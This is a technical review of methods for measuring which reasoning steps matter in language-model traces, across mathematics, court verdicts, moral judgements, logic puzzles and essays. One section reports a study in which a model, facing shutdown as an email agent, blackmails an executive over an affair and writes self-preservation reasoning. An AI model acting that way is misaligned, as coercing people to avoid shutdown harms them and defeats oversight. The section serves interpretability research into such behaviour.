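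The logarithm in the formula can reverse the ranking of two sentences. Suppose a block changes one token in a ten-token sentence a great deal ($D_t = 2$) and barely affects the other nine ($D_t = 0.001$), while every token in a second sentence changes slightly ($D_t = 0.01$). The plain averages are 0.2 for the first sentence and 0.01 for the second. With logarithms, the first scores −6.1 and the second scores higher, at −4.6. If the one token that changed a great deal was a number carried over from the blocked sentence, the logarithm hides the dependence the researcher was looking for.

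Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that Bogdan and colleagues specify the logarithm in their paper but leave it out of their code. Wei and colleagues compared the two versions by deleting the highest-ranked earlier steps and measuring how much less probable the later text became. On GSM8K, the version without the logarithm did better for all four models tested, by 6–7% for three and 64% for Qwen3-8B.

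### How well the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues report several correlations, which describe quite different kinds of agreement.

| What they compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Kurtosis of each head on one half of the problems and on the other half | 0.67 |
| Sentence scores from two of the top 16 receiver heads | 0.60 |
| Sentence scores from two randomly chosen heads | 0.45 |
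| Receiver-head scores and resampled effects on later sentences | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head scores and suppression effects | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

The 0.67 is a split-half reliability. Mostly the same heads concentrate their attention across different MATH problems, so receiver heads are a stable feature of this model, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to matter.

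Random heads show an agreement of 0.45, so most of the 0.60 between receiver heads is agreement that any two heads would show, perhaps because some positions in a trace attract attention from heads in general. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) selects heads by how far back they attend and finds that their attention peaks coincide with those of receiver heads 61% of the time, against a baseline of 22%. This suggests that the exact rule for choosing heads isn't critical, but both rules use attention, so they could share the same errors.

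The main test of these measures is how well they correlate with resampling, and the correlations are low. Bogdan and colleagues still call the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that rollouts are noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. They are right that the agreement is consistent. The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces for receiver heads and in 19 for suppression, which would be very unlikely if the measures were unrelated.

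Two correlated scores can still pick out mostly different steps. Suppose two scores have a rank correlation of 0.22 and are jointly normal. About 18% of the sentences in the top tenth on one score would then be in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10% by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, the two top-14 lists would share two or three sentences. Real attention scores have a few extreme values, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller, but using receiver heads in place of resampling would probably produce a mostly different list.

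Noise lowers a correlation, so the underlying agreement is probably higher than 0.2. The argument about different targets gives less support to the attention measures. If suppression measures something other than total effect, a low correlation doesn't count against it, but a low positive correlation is also weak evidence that suppression finds the steps with a large total effect.

A shared influence, such as the distance between sentences, could also produce some of the correlation. If suppression and resampling effects both fade with distance, they will be correlated even if neither identifies the right sentences. This might contribute to the higher correlation of 0.34 at short range, although Bogdan and colleagues expected a higher one there anyway, because direct effects should make up more of the total effect between neighbouring sentences.

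These comparisons all test attention against a sentence's effect on later sentences, and none tests it against the effect on the final answer, which is what makes a step pivotal. The evidence on the final answer is indirect and comes from comparing which types of sentence rank highest by each measure. Planning and uncertainty management rank highest by both receiver-head scores and counterfactual importance, but self-checking does not. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues conclude that black-box and white-box methods "converge on same sentences". This is mostly right for broad types of sentence, but the correlations don't support it for individual sentences.

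There is also no rule for choosing how many heads to use on a new task. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 16 to compare sentence types, the top 32 for the base-16 trace and the top 64 for the correlation with resampling. With the second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they used 64 to compare sentence types because this made the differences clearer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) already applies receiver-head scores to traces for MMLU as well as MATH, but applying the scores to a new task does not test whether they work there.

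### Tests that remove heads or steps

Bogdan and colleagues also disabled receiver heads and measured the model's accuracy on 32 MATH problems. With no heads disabled, accuracy was 64%. It fell to 28% when they disabled 512 receiver heads, and to 37% when they disabled 512 other heads in the same layers (including some receiver heads where there were too few others). With 256 heads disabled, the figures were close, at 49% and 53%. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the difference was clear only when the researchers disabled over a quarter of the model's attention heads, so this test is weak evidence about the 16 heads used to score sentences.

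If receiver heads carry the influence of plans to later text, disabling them should make planning sentences less important. An informal blog post, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, reports that disabling them instead doubled the counterfactual importance of these sentences. But the post used only one problem and 12 rollouts, far too few to settle the question. It also found no significant effect in Qwen3-14B.

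Removing steps gives more useful evidence. *ATTNPO* (2026) scores each step by the attention it receives while the model writes its final solution. Deleting the 30% of steps with the highest scores made the model less likely to solve a problem within 32 attempts, while deleting the lowest 30% had little effect. Only some attention heads, mainly in the middle and later layers, distinguished essential steps from redundant ones, and combining several heads helped little. Attention can therefore be good enough to discard redundant steps even if it can't identify the one step that decided the answer.

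Wei and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the suppression score, comparing it with their own method. Their method deletes each step, runs the model over the rest of the trace and measures how much the probability of the model's original text falls. On GSM8K, it did 3–19% better than the suppression score without the logarithm, depending on the model. The results were similar on harder mathematics, science questions and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects including law and history. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two methods performed almost equally well.

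The test somewhat favours their method, since it rewards finding deletions that make the original text less probable, which is what their method measures. But the suppression score did much better than asking a language model to rank the steps. A method that used less computation and altered attention in only one layer did far worse than either. So the score seems to capture real dependence between steps in several subjects. However, every question in these datasets has a correct answer, and the test measures the probability of a fixed text, so it can't show which steps would have changed a verdict.

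High attention also doesn't show whether an influence is helpful. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) finds that pivotal words in the prompt receive 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention. Attention could flag these words but could not separate the ones the model needed from the ones that misled it.

### Long traces that restate facts

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score in two opposite ways. Attention weights sum to 1, so a late sentence shares attention with more sentences, which lowers its score. For example, two important sentences might each get half of the attention around sentence 20, while ten might each get a tenth around sentence 100. But sentences also attend more to nearby text, and a late sentence is close to everything that follows it, which raises its score. These two effects need not cancel.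 Bogdan and colleagues found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their results, and their only correction was to leave out nearby sentences.

Both effects should grow with the length of the trace, and they can distort comparisons between types of sentence. If a model starts its reasoning about a court case by listing the facts and weighs them only at the end, fact sentences may score differently from the rest only because of where they occur. Suppression scores have a related problem, since an early sentence has more later text to influence. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses suppression to weight sentences when shrinking a reasoning model, subtracts a correction for this.

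Repeated steps are a further difficulty because, according to *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), attention tends to concentrate on the later occurrence. Suppose a model notes early on that Steven Brooks had 47 grams of cocaine, leans towards "guilty" because of it, and mentions the figure again just before its verdict. The last mention may well get the highest score, although the first one swayed the model. If there are many mentions, each may get only a small share of the attention, and the fact will look unimportant wherever it appears.

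Suppression has a different weakness. Models don't normally encounter text that they can't attend to, so blocking a sentence puts the model in an unfamiliar state, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Its predictions may change because the input is strange, even if the later text didn't depend on the sentence. Blocking randomly chosen sentences for comparison helps, since that input is just as strange.

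*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) made that comparison using Olmo-3-7B and addition problems, where we know exactly which intermediate results matter. With the trace held fixed, blocking a step that uses a carried digit (such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6") changed the fully trained model's later predictions more than blocking most other kinds of step. But when the model wrote its own continuation with the block still in place, blocking the carry step changed the relevant digit of the answer hardly more often than blocking a random step.

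This seems to happen because the preceding step usually states the carry as well. When Dalton blocked both steps together, the fully trained model's answers changed significantly more often than when he blocked random pairs. Other digits changed too, and the model sometimes failed to finish, so losing the carry can't explain the whole effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same kind of recovery after changes to a single step and attributes it to redundancy in the trace. A low suppression score may therefore mean only that the model could find the information elsewhere.

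In a court case, a fact from a blocked sentence is nearly always available elsewhere, because the facts are also in the prompt. Blocking the sentence about the 47 grams leaves the indictment visible, along with any other mention in the trace. Restatement can also make a score misleadingly high. If the model repeats an earlier sentence almost word for word, blocking the original will probably make the repetition much harder to predict, even if the repetition contributes nothing to the verdict.

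Blocking every mention of a fact at once would address the redundancy. *KisMATH* (2025) does something similar on GSM8K by suppressing attention to the tokens along a whole path of reasoning, which makes the model significantly less certain of its answer. But blocking more text makes the input even less like the text the model was trained on, so a fair control would have to block the same amount of unrelated text.

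Even two very similar tasks can give different results. Dalton repeated the fixed-trace analysis on subtraction, where borrowing takes the place of carrying. The importance of the borrowing steps varied less between training stages than that of the carrying steps had.

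## The same tools applied to legal, moral and agentic decisions

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied both resampling and attention measures to criminal cases, such as that of Steven Brooks, who had 47 grams of cocaine. They did the work in five days as the final project of a training course called ARENA, so it is a pilot study.

Claude 4.5 Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote 92 cases, each with a defendant, a charge and an indictment containing ambiguous evidence. A system prompt told the model under study that it was assisting a judge. The model was instructed to answer "innocent" instead of the usual "not guilty" because "innocent" is a single token, which makes its probability easy to measure.

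Most of the analysis covers the 18 cases labeled ambiguous, in which three to seven of ten sampled traces ended in "guilty". Ten traces give only a rough idea of how evenly a model's verdicts are split. A model that reaches "guilty" 80% of the time would still fall in that range about a third of the time, so some of the 18 cases may have had fairly consistent verdicts.

Different methods ran on different models:

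| Method | Model | Amount of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 18 cases, 100 rollouts |
| Resampling, smaller repeat | Qwen 1.5B | 5 cases, 10 rollouts |
| Removing sentences, receiver heads, forced verdicts, probes | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 cases to train the probes |

JeaniceK and colleagues give the number of rollouts per case, but presumably mean per sentence, as in the code they adapted.

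### Facts among the pivotal sentences

In the court cases, replacing some sentences shifted the verdicts by 40 to 100 percentage points, while replacing others made little difference. With 100 rollouts, shifts that large are much larger than chance variation. With ten, they are weaker evidence, because two batches of ten drawn from the same 50/50 split differ by 40 points or more about one time in nine. A trace of 30 sentences would contain about three such shifts by chance.

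GPT-4o sorted the sentences into the categories used for mathematics. JeaniceK and colleagues found that both models were recalling facts in most of the pivotal sentences. This could be simply because the traces contain so many sentences of this kind.

Suppose a trace has 40 fact sentences, of which 8 are pivotal, and 4 planning sentences, of which 2 are pivotal. The share of pivotal sentences that are facts is

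$$P(\text{fact} \mid \text{pivotal}) = \frac{8}{8+2} = 80\%$$

but the chance that a sentence of each type is pivotal is

$$P(\text{pivotal} \mid \text{fact}) = \frac{8}{40} = 20\%, \qquad P(\text{pivotal} \mid \text{planning}) = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

A planning sentence is two and a half times as likely to be pivotal as a fact sentence. Fact sentences still make up most of the pivotal ones because they outnumber planning sentences ten to one.

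The mathematics result is closer to the second pair of percentages. Bogdan and colleagues averaged importance within each sentence type, so a type didn't score higher just for being common. JeaniceK and colleagues describe which types the pivotal sentences belonged to. Both findings could be true of the same trace, and in the example above the method used for mathematics would probably rank planning first. The court cases therefore don't yet contradict the finding that planning sentences matter most.

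### Attention and repeated facts

JeaniceK and colleagues compared attention with importance by averaging the attention each sentence received over the whole trace. Recent sentences received the most, whatever their effect on the verdict, and most pivotal sentences received less than average. The correlation between attention and importance was 0.23. They also checked whether the verdict sentence attends especially to pivotal sentences, and found this only in a few hand-picked instances.

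The legal correlation gives no reason to think that the methods agree less on court cases than on mathematics. JeaniceK and colleagues describe the agreement between methods in the original study as high, but the corresponding correlation for mathematics, between receiver-head scores and resampling, was only 0.22, close to the legal one. This closeness may be a coincidence, because the two correlations measure different things. The one for mathematics used selected attention heads, left out nearby sentences and concerned effects on later sentences, while the legal one used average attention and concerned the verdict.

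The legal correlation is also imprecise. JeaniceK and colleagues don't say which model it comes from or how many sentences it covers, though the heatmap beside it is from Qwen 1.5B, which had only ten rollouts. If it came from a single trace of 30 sentences, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.55. They acknowledge that the correlation might be weak only because they had too little data.

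Next they measured how sentences depend on one another. They deleted a sentence from the trace, rather than blocking attention to it, and recorded how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Deleting text also shifts the position of everything after it. The deletion usually affected the next sentence most.

Some effects reached further. In the Brooks case, deleting sentence 3 noticeably changed the predictions for sentence 19. Both sentences begin "The prosecution says" and mention the legal threshold. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that links like this one come from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current text and copy what came after it. If so, the link reflects shared wording and is weak evidence about the argument.

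They followed the strongest links to extract a chain of seven sentences from the Brooks trace. It runs from the 28-gram threshold to the question of intent, then to Brooks's heavy use, the lack of evidence of sales and a leaning towards "innocent". They find the chain fairly coherent, if repetitive. Coherence is a weak test, though, because almost any handful of sentences taken in order from a coherent trace would read as an argument. A better test would be to replace sentences in the chain and check whether the verdict changes more often than when sentences outside it are replaced.

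Deleting sentences from the indictment gave the clearest result. Each deletion most affected the trace sentences that restated the deleted fact. Effects that seemed to reach further into the trace also turned out to be on later restatements. As with attention suppression, an effect on a restatement doesn't show that the fact contributed to the verdict. JeaniceK and colleagues didn't have time to delete all the restatements as well.

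The paper found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31, with the same kind of concentrated attention as in mathematics. It interprets this as a general feature of the architecture, which seems plausible.

### Following the verdict through a trace

Forced answers offer a way to watch the verdict form. After each sentence, JeaniceK and colleagues inserted the text "VERDICT:" and compared the model's scores for the two possible tokens. The difference between the scores equals the log of the odds:

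$$\ell_i = \ln \frac{P(\text{innocent} \mid S_1,\ldots,S_i)}{P(\text{guilty} \mid S_1,\ldots,S_i)}$$

A positive value means that the model leans towards "innocent" after sentence $i$, and a negative value that it leans towards "guilty".

The model's leaning went back and forth, sometimes changing sides in the last few sentences. In the Brooks case, it moved sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence in which the model weighed the quantity and paraphernalia. It returned to neutral after the next sentence, in which the model wrote that Brooks used the scale for dieting and the bags for food. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that, in at least some cases, the model was deliberating and not just justifying a verdict it had already reached.

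Alternatively, a forced verdict may mostly reflect whatever the model has just written. If the model could go on reasoning, it would probably mention the scale and the bags anyway, and the expected verdict might hardly change from one sentence to the next. Resampling the same trace with the same model would distinguish these explanations, but the resampling used the 70B and 1.5B models, while the forced verdicts came from the 8B model.

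JeaniceK and colleagues then trained probes to predict the leaning from the model's activations. They tried six designs at three layers, training on 16 cases and testing on other cases. A prediction counted as correct if it had the right sign. The table gives the accuracy of each design at its best layer when trained on the last 34% of each trace.

| Probe | Accuracy on new court cases |
| --- | --- |
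| Attention | 95% |
| Small neural network, averaged activations | 81% |
| Linear, averaged activations | 72% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 50% |
| Multimax | 33% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 24% |

The attention probe learns which tokens to take information from, and it still reached 85% when trained on only the last tenth of each trace. The probes were also not systematically worse on ambiguous cases.

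The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the same verdict may also score well. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that the worst probes always predict one verdict. If the probe with 24% accuracy does this, always predicting the opposite verdict would be right about 76% of the time. The attention probe clearly beats that, but the linear probe, at 72%, doesn't. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer for each design.

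JeaniceK and colleagues report weaker results on judgements outside criminal law, but they give no figures and don't name the other domains. A probe that had learned to recognise incriminating facts, and nothing general about which way a model is leaning, would show the same pattern, doing well on new court cases and worse elsewhere.

### Planning and self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

If facts matter more than plans in judgement tasks generally, planning should matter little when a model has to decide how to act. Macar and colleagues studied such a decision in a scenario adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. It learns from the emails that the company will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5 pm, and that only the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, can stop this. It also learns from other emails that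 Johnson is having an affair.

For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from explicit blackmail and veiled threats down to professional appeals and acceptance. A language model also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

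Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for every sentence type. But counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where a sentence's content never reappears, was higher for planning sentences and only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats for self-preservation sentences. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds of resampling.

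The finding about self-preservation is the stronger of the two. A model can blackmail someone without ever writing that it wants to survive, so removing such statements doesn't determine the outcome in advance. The result is also more convincing because plans that emphasised survival were labelled as self-preservation. Including them should have raised the self-preservation group's score, yet it stayed close to zero. Macar and colleagues also inserted handwritten and resampled self-preservation sentences into traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed.

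The high score for planning is harder to interpret. A typical planning sentence describes a plan to threaten Kyle with exposure unless he cancels the wipe. Rollouts without anything similar will rarely end in blackmail, because the plan is almost the same as the decision. In mathematics, a plan to convert a number to decimal does not determine the answer. A sentence such as "I'm leaning towards innocent" in a court case may resemble the blackmail plan more than any planning sentence in mathematics does.

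The other categories don't match either. In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues report that sentences identifying leverage were also more important than those about self-preservation. One example of leverage, that Kyle is having an affair, is a fact from the emails and would probably have counted as fact retrieval under the scheme used for court cases. So the blackmail scenario and the court cases may have more in common than the labels "planning" and "facts" suggest.

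Macar and colleagues avoided fixed categories in another experiment, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a job in information technology. They chose eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, with an average of 46% "yes". For each résumé and version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 traces, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences into clusters. The effect of a cluster $C$ is the average change in the probability of an interview when the model writes one of its sentences:

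$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid S_1,\ldots,S_i) - P(\text{yes} \mid S_1,\ldots,S_{i-1})\right]$$

Pooling many traces makes up for having only one rollout per sentence. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified were among the most harmful to the candidate's chances. Information unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often lowered those chances too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

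The clusters also showed how bias entered the decisions. Some points came up more often for Black women than for white men with the same résumé, and these differences in frequency correlated with each point's effect on the decision (0.25). The pivotal sentences here are part fact and part evaluation, so neither "planning" nor "fact retrieval" describes them well.

The blackmail study came close to a direct test of whether its tool found the right positions. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing attitudes such as doubt or ethical concern at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, and then at random positions as a control. Resampled insertions worked better than handwritten ones at both sets of positions, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated blackmail entirely. But Macar and colleagues used the control to compare kinds of insertion.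 They don't say whether insertions had more effect at the high-scoring positions than at the random ones, which one would need to know to judge the tool.

### Small changes to the prompt

Two further studies kept the task the same and changed the prompt. Du and colleagues used Scruples, a collection of anecdotes from an online forum where people describe something they did and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. They took the 100 anecdotes with the most "wrong" votes from part of the collection and asked Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, for a verdict on each. In a second version of each prompt, they added a one-sentence cue saying that an expert thinks the author is not in the wrong.

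With the cue, the share of traces containing at least one pivotal step fell from 58% to 15%. This 43-point drop has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of steps that were pivotal fell from 5.0% to 1.4%.

The model's verdict already matched the cue on 37 anecdotes before it saw the cue, changed to match on another 58, and still differed on the remaining five. (These 58 anecdotes are not the 58% of traces with a pivotal step.) The drop in pivotal steps occurred both where the verdict changed and where it had matched from the start. There was no visible drop in the other five, but Du and colleagues rightly draw no firm conclusion from so few.

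In the example shown, the probability of the final verdict stayed close to 1 throughout the trace with the cue, so the steps could add almost nothing to it. The low count therefore probably reflects a verdict that the cue had settled in advance, rather than a failure of the method on moral questions.

The Scruples test also allows a rare comparison between mathematics and moral judgement, because Du and colleagues used the same model and much the same labelling procedure for both. Whether moral judgement has more pivotal steps depends almost entirely on whether one counts them as a share of all steps or per trace. In thinking mode, about 0.5% of steps were pivotal in mathematics, against 5.0% for the anecdotes without the cue. But the mathematics traces were far longer, and their steps were paragraphs instead of sentences. Mathematics traces had about 0.8 pivotal steps each, and the anecdote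 traces, at 18.9 steps per trace, had roughly 0.9.

This model provides limited evidence about moral reasoning. In the published trace with the cue, it interpreted NTA, the forum's abbreviation for a verdict that the post's author is not at fault, as "Never Too Agile". Du and colleagues also don't report which types of step were pivotal, so their test can't show whether pivotal steps tend to be facts or plans.

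The other study does report types, but for logic puzzles with checkable answers. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to reason from premises that contradict common knowledge. Average accuracy was 72% when a puzzle agreed with the models' knowledge and 58% when it didn't. They then tried Flag & Reason, in which the model first says whether the conclusion is true in the real world, then works out in a second prompt whether it follows from the premises. This halved the gap to 7 points, but putting both questions into one prompt brought no improvement.

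Joishy and colleagues measured the importance of the steps to explain the improvement. In their main account, the most important sentences shifted from fact retrieval and uncertainty management to planning and active computation. They suggest that facts that conflict with the premises had been distracting the model, and that flagging the conflict first let it proceed with the deduction.

Their more detailed results show a smaller shift. Planning was already one of the two most important sentence types under the normal prompt, along with fact retrieval. With Flag & Reason, planning stayed near the top and computation replaced fact retrieval. As in the earlier printer example, importance here means a sentence's effect on later sentences, so a sentence could be important without changing the answer.

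The sentence labels are also a problem. In one puzzle, the premises are that some aircraft are not planes, and that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered that it does not. A sentence in its trace correctly concludes that the condition for all aircraft to be planes is not met. This deduction solves the puzzle, although the model failed to use it in its answer. The labelling model marked the sentence as "plan generation", even though the scheme's definition of active computation includes deductions. If many sentences were mislabelled in this way, the prominence of planning may be partly an artefact.

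When Joishy and colleagues swapped "cars" and "vehicles" in the puzzle, the model gave the right answer. The most influential types of steps also changed, from problem setup, fact retrieval and planning to active computation, fact retrieval and problem setup. These are only two traces, but both versions of the puzzle had the same logical form.

For part of the analysis, Joishy and colleagues chose puzzles that the model got wrong under the normal prompt and right with Flag & Reason. In these puzzles, the model spent more of its text on facts and doubt under the normal prompt, and more on computation with Flag & Reason. Because the prompt and the correctness of the answer changed together, this difference may not be due to the prompt alone. Du and colleagues found that in mathematics, correct and incorrect responses differ in which steps are pivotal even when the prompt is the same.

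### Task, model, prompt or counting

The studies differ in so many ways that one can't compare their leading types of step directly.

| Task | Model | What importance refers to | Leading types of step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (Bogdan and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Final answer | Planning and uncertainty management, by average score |
| Court cases (JeaniceK and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Verdict | Fact retrieval, by number of pivotal sentences |
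| Blackmail (Macar and colleagues) | Four models with at least 32 billion parameters | Kind of response | Planning, by average score with the content absent |
| Moral anecdotes (Du and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | The model's own verdict | Not reported |
| Logic with false premises (Joishy and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B in the worked example | Later sentences | Planning and fact retrieval, or planning and computation with Flag & Reason |

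The large number of fact sentences in the court cases is the difference from mathematics most likely to come from the task. Both models that JeaniceK and colleagues resampled wrote many of them, and an indictment gives a model plenty of facts to repeat. Their number alone would be enough to make most pivotal sentences facts, even if each one were no more likely to matter than in mathematics. A verdict may also depend on facts in a deeper way, as JeaniceK and colleagues believe, but their counts don't show this.

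The choice of model probably matters less for the contrast between facts and plans. In mathematics, sentence types ranked in the same order for a Qwen and a Llama model, and in the court cases, fact sentences ranked first for both models. But nobody has yet run the same model on both tasks with the same measure. The choice of model matters much more when comparing methods within the court cases, because JeaniceK and colleagues changed the model along with the method.

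A prompt can change the number of pivotal steps by settling the answer in advance, and it may also change their types. The court cases, unlike the mathematics problems, came with a long indictment and an instruction to assist a judge. A shorter indictment might produce fewer fact sentences, even though the case would require just as much judgement.

The counting question is the easiest to resolve, because JeaniceK and colleagues already have the rollouts and labels for their 18 cases. They could divide the number of pivotal sentences of each type by the total number of sentences of that type, which would show whether a fact is really more likely than a plan to change a verdict.

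## Measuring importance when there is no single right answer

Every resampling measure needs a definite outcome to compare. Bachmann and colleagues use a correct completion as the outcome, and Du and colleagues use a particular answer. An essay, a plan or a design can end in any number of ways, so it has no single correct completion or answer to use.

Treating each distinct text as a separate outcome doesn't help, because essays written from just before a step and from just after it would share no outcomes. Every step would then get the highest possible score, even one like "Okay, let me think".

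A researcher therefore has to reduce each output to something that can occur more than once. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call the result an outcome representation, $R$. With it, one can write the effect of a step in a general form:

$$\text{effect}(S_i) = d\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid S_i \text{ kept}],\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid S_i \text{ replaced}]\big)$$

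Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts and $d$ is a distance measure. If $R$ records which of several answers a rollout reached, the two averages are distributions of answers. $R$ can also be a quality score or an embedding of the whole text.

One theory of why traces help runs into the same difficulty. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats a question as a choice among $N$ possible answers, and a trace as a series of smaller choices. Its bound on the error of a direct answer is proportional to $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ here is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. If the trace offers $m_k$ options at step $k$, the bound is proportional to $\sum_k m_k^{2/d}$ instead. With $d = 2$ and 64 possible answers, $N^{2/d}$ is 64, while the sum for three choices among four options is $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$.

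In this picture, reasoning forms a tree, and a pivotal step is a branch that leads to different answers. Nadgir and colleagues caution that their theory may not fully cover creative writing, where acceptable answers are as varied as the possible prompts and the tree is ambiguous or may not exist. Anyone who groups essays to count them is in effect deciding which ones to treat as the same answer.

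### An invented policy brief

In an invented example, a model is writing a traffic brief for a city council. Half of the rollouts from one point in its trace recommend a congestion charge, and half recommend more buses. A judge gives the briefs an average score of 6.0 out of 10. The table shows two steps that the model might write next.

| Step | Briefs that recommend the charge | Divergence between topics (nats) | Average quality |
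| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The council needs revenue" | 50% → 95% | 0.83 | 6.0 → 6.0 |
| "I should check each figure against its source" | 50% → 50% | 0 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

The revenue step is pivotal to explaining why the council received this advice, and the checking step is pivotal to explaining why the brief was good. Both measurements are correct, and more resampling could not rule either one out.

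The revenue step leaves the average quality unchanged only because both kinds of brief are equally good. If briefs about the charge averaged 7 and briefs about buses averaged 5, the same step would raise the overall average from 6.0 to 6.9 without improving either kind. Comparing quality within each topic would separate the step's effect on quality from its effect on which topic the brief covers.

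### Clusters of similar outputs

Clustering captures what the model ended up writing about or recommending. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". The next word could be "hotel" or "spaceship", which would lead to very different stories. That choice is pivotal if the clusters are genres, but it may not matter if they are happy and sad endings.

Cluster size also affects the result. With two clusters for the traffic brief, a step that raises the proposed charge from £5 to £15 has no measurable effect. With very small clusters, almost every brief is in its own cluster, so all steps look important again.

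Bigelow and colleagues applied their method to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and resampled single tokens instead of sentences. At each position, they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 completions from it, and used a second model to extract the final answers. They then looked for sudden changes in the distribution of answers along the original response. Analysing one response took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 examples for each of seven tasks.

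At least one sudden change occurred in 63% of responses on a task that involves joining the last letters of four names, 27% on GSM8K and 7% on story writing. The prompt required each story to end with one of two given sentences, and $R$ recorded only which one the model used. One sentence was a sensible ending and the other was not, so the model may have been likely to choose the sensible one from the start. The setting, characters and tone could all change without affecting $R$, so stories may have pivotal points that this measure missed.

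Another statistic from the same experiment makes stories look much less stable. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that the model finishes a response without sampling an alternative token that greatly shifts the outcomes. The average was 27% for stories, 26% for questions that require combining several facts, and 18% for GSM8K. This estimate includes paths the model could have taken, whereas sudden changes show up only along the path it took. The two statistics were almost uncorrelated across examples.

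For outputs with no fixed endings, Bigelow and colleagues suggest using an embedding of the text as $R$, but they didn't try it. Averaging embeddings could hide real changes. For example, a step that turns a mixture of comic and tragic stories into uniformly bittersweet ones might barely change the average embedding.

Researchers also have to decide how far apart two embeddings must be to count as different. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) did this for CREATE, a benchmark that asks models for many different connections between two things, such as a racing driver and another driver's partner. They measured distance as one minus the cosine similarity. Answers less than 0.4 apart were nearly always variations on one connection, while answers more than 0.7 apart differed substantially. They chose these thresholds by inspecting short chains of facts, so essays would need separate ones.

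### Quality scores

A quality score measures how good the output is, regardless of its topic. Because it reduces the output to one number, large effects can be detected with few rollouts. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 16 rollouts on each side are enough to detect a 1.5-point difference 80% of the time. Detecting a half-point difference at the same rate takes about 140 on each side.

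The judge is usually another language model, and its absolute scores may not mean much. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) recommends keeping absolute literary scores separate from comparisons between conditions. Resampling needs only the comparison, so it doesn't matter if the judge scores every essay one point too high. A bias is more serious when the step changes the quality that the judge favors. For example, if a judge prefers long essays, a step that makes the essay longer will seem to improve it.

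Scoring structure, originality and other qualities separately may not solve this. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), a paper on models that review stories, treats strong correlations between such scores as a sign that they may all reflect one general impression. If so, a step that improved only the ending could appear to improve the originality too.

The judge can also compare texts directly. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each text with a high-quality reference, awarding 1 for a better text, 0.5 for an equal one and 0 for a worse one. They argue that comparing texts reveals subtler differences than scoring each one separately. The average of these scores over many rollouts lies between 0 and 1, so researchers could use it in place of a probability when calculating a step's advantage. The result would still depend on which reference they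 chose.

A reasoning step can change the spread of scores without changing the average. For example, essays might all score 6 without the step, but half might score 3 and half 9 with it. Comparing the full distributions would reveal this difference, while comparing averages would not.

If a task asks for several ideas at once, variety is also part of the outcome. Wadhwa and colleagues put the ideas in whichever order gives the highest total and score the set by

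$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \gamma^{k-1}\, q_k\, \delta_k$$

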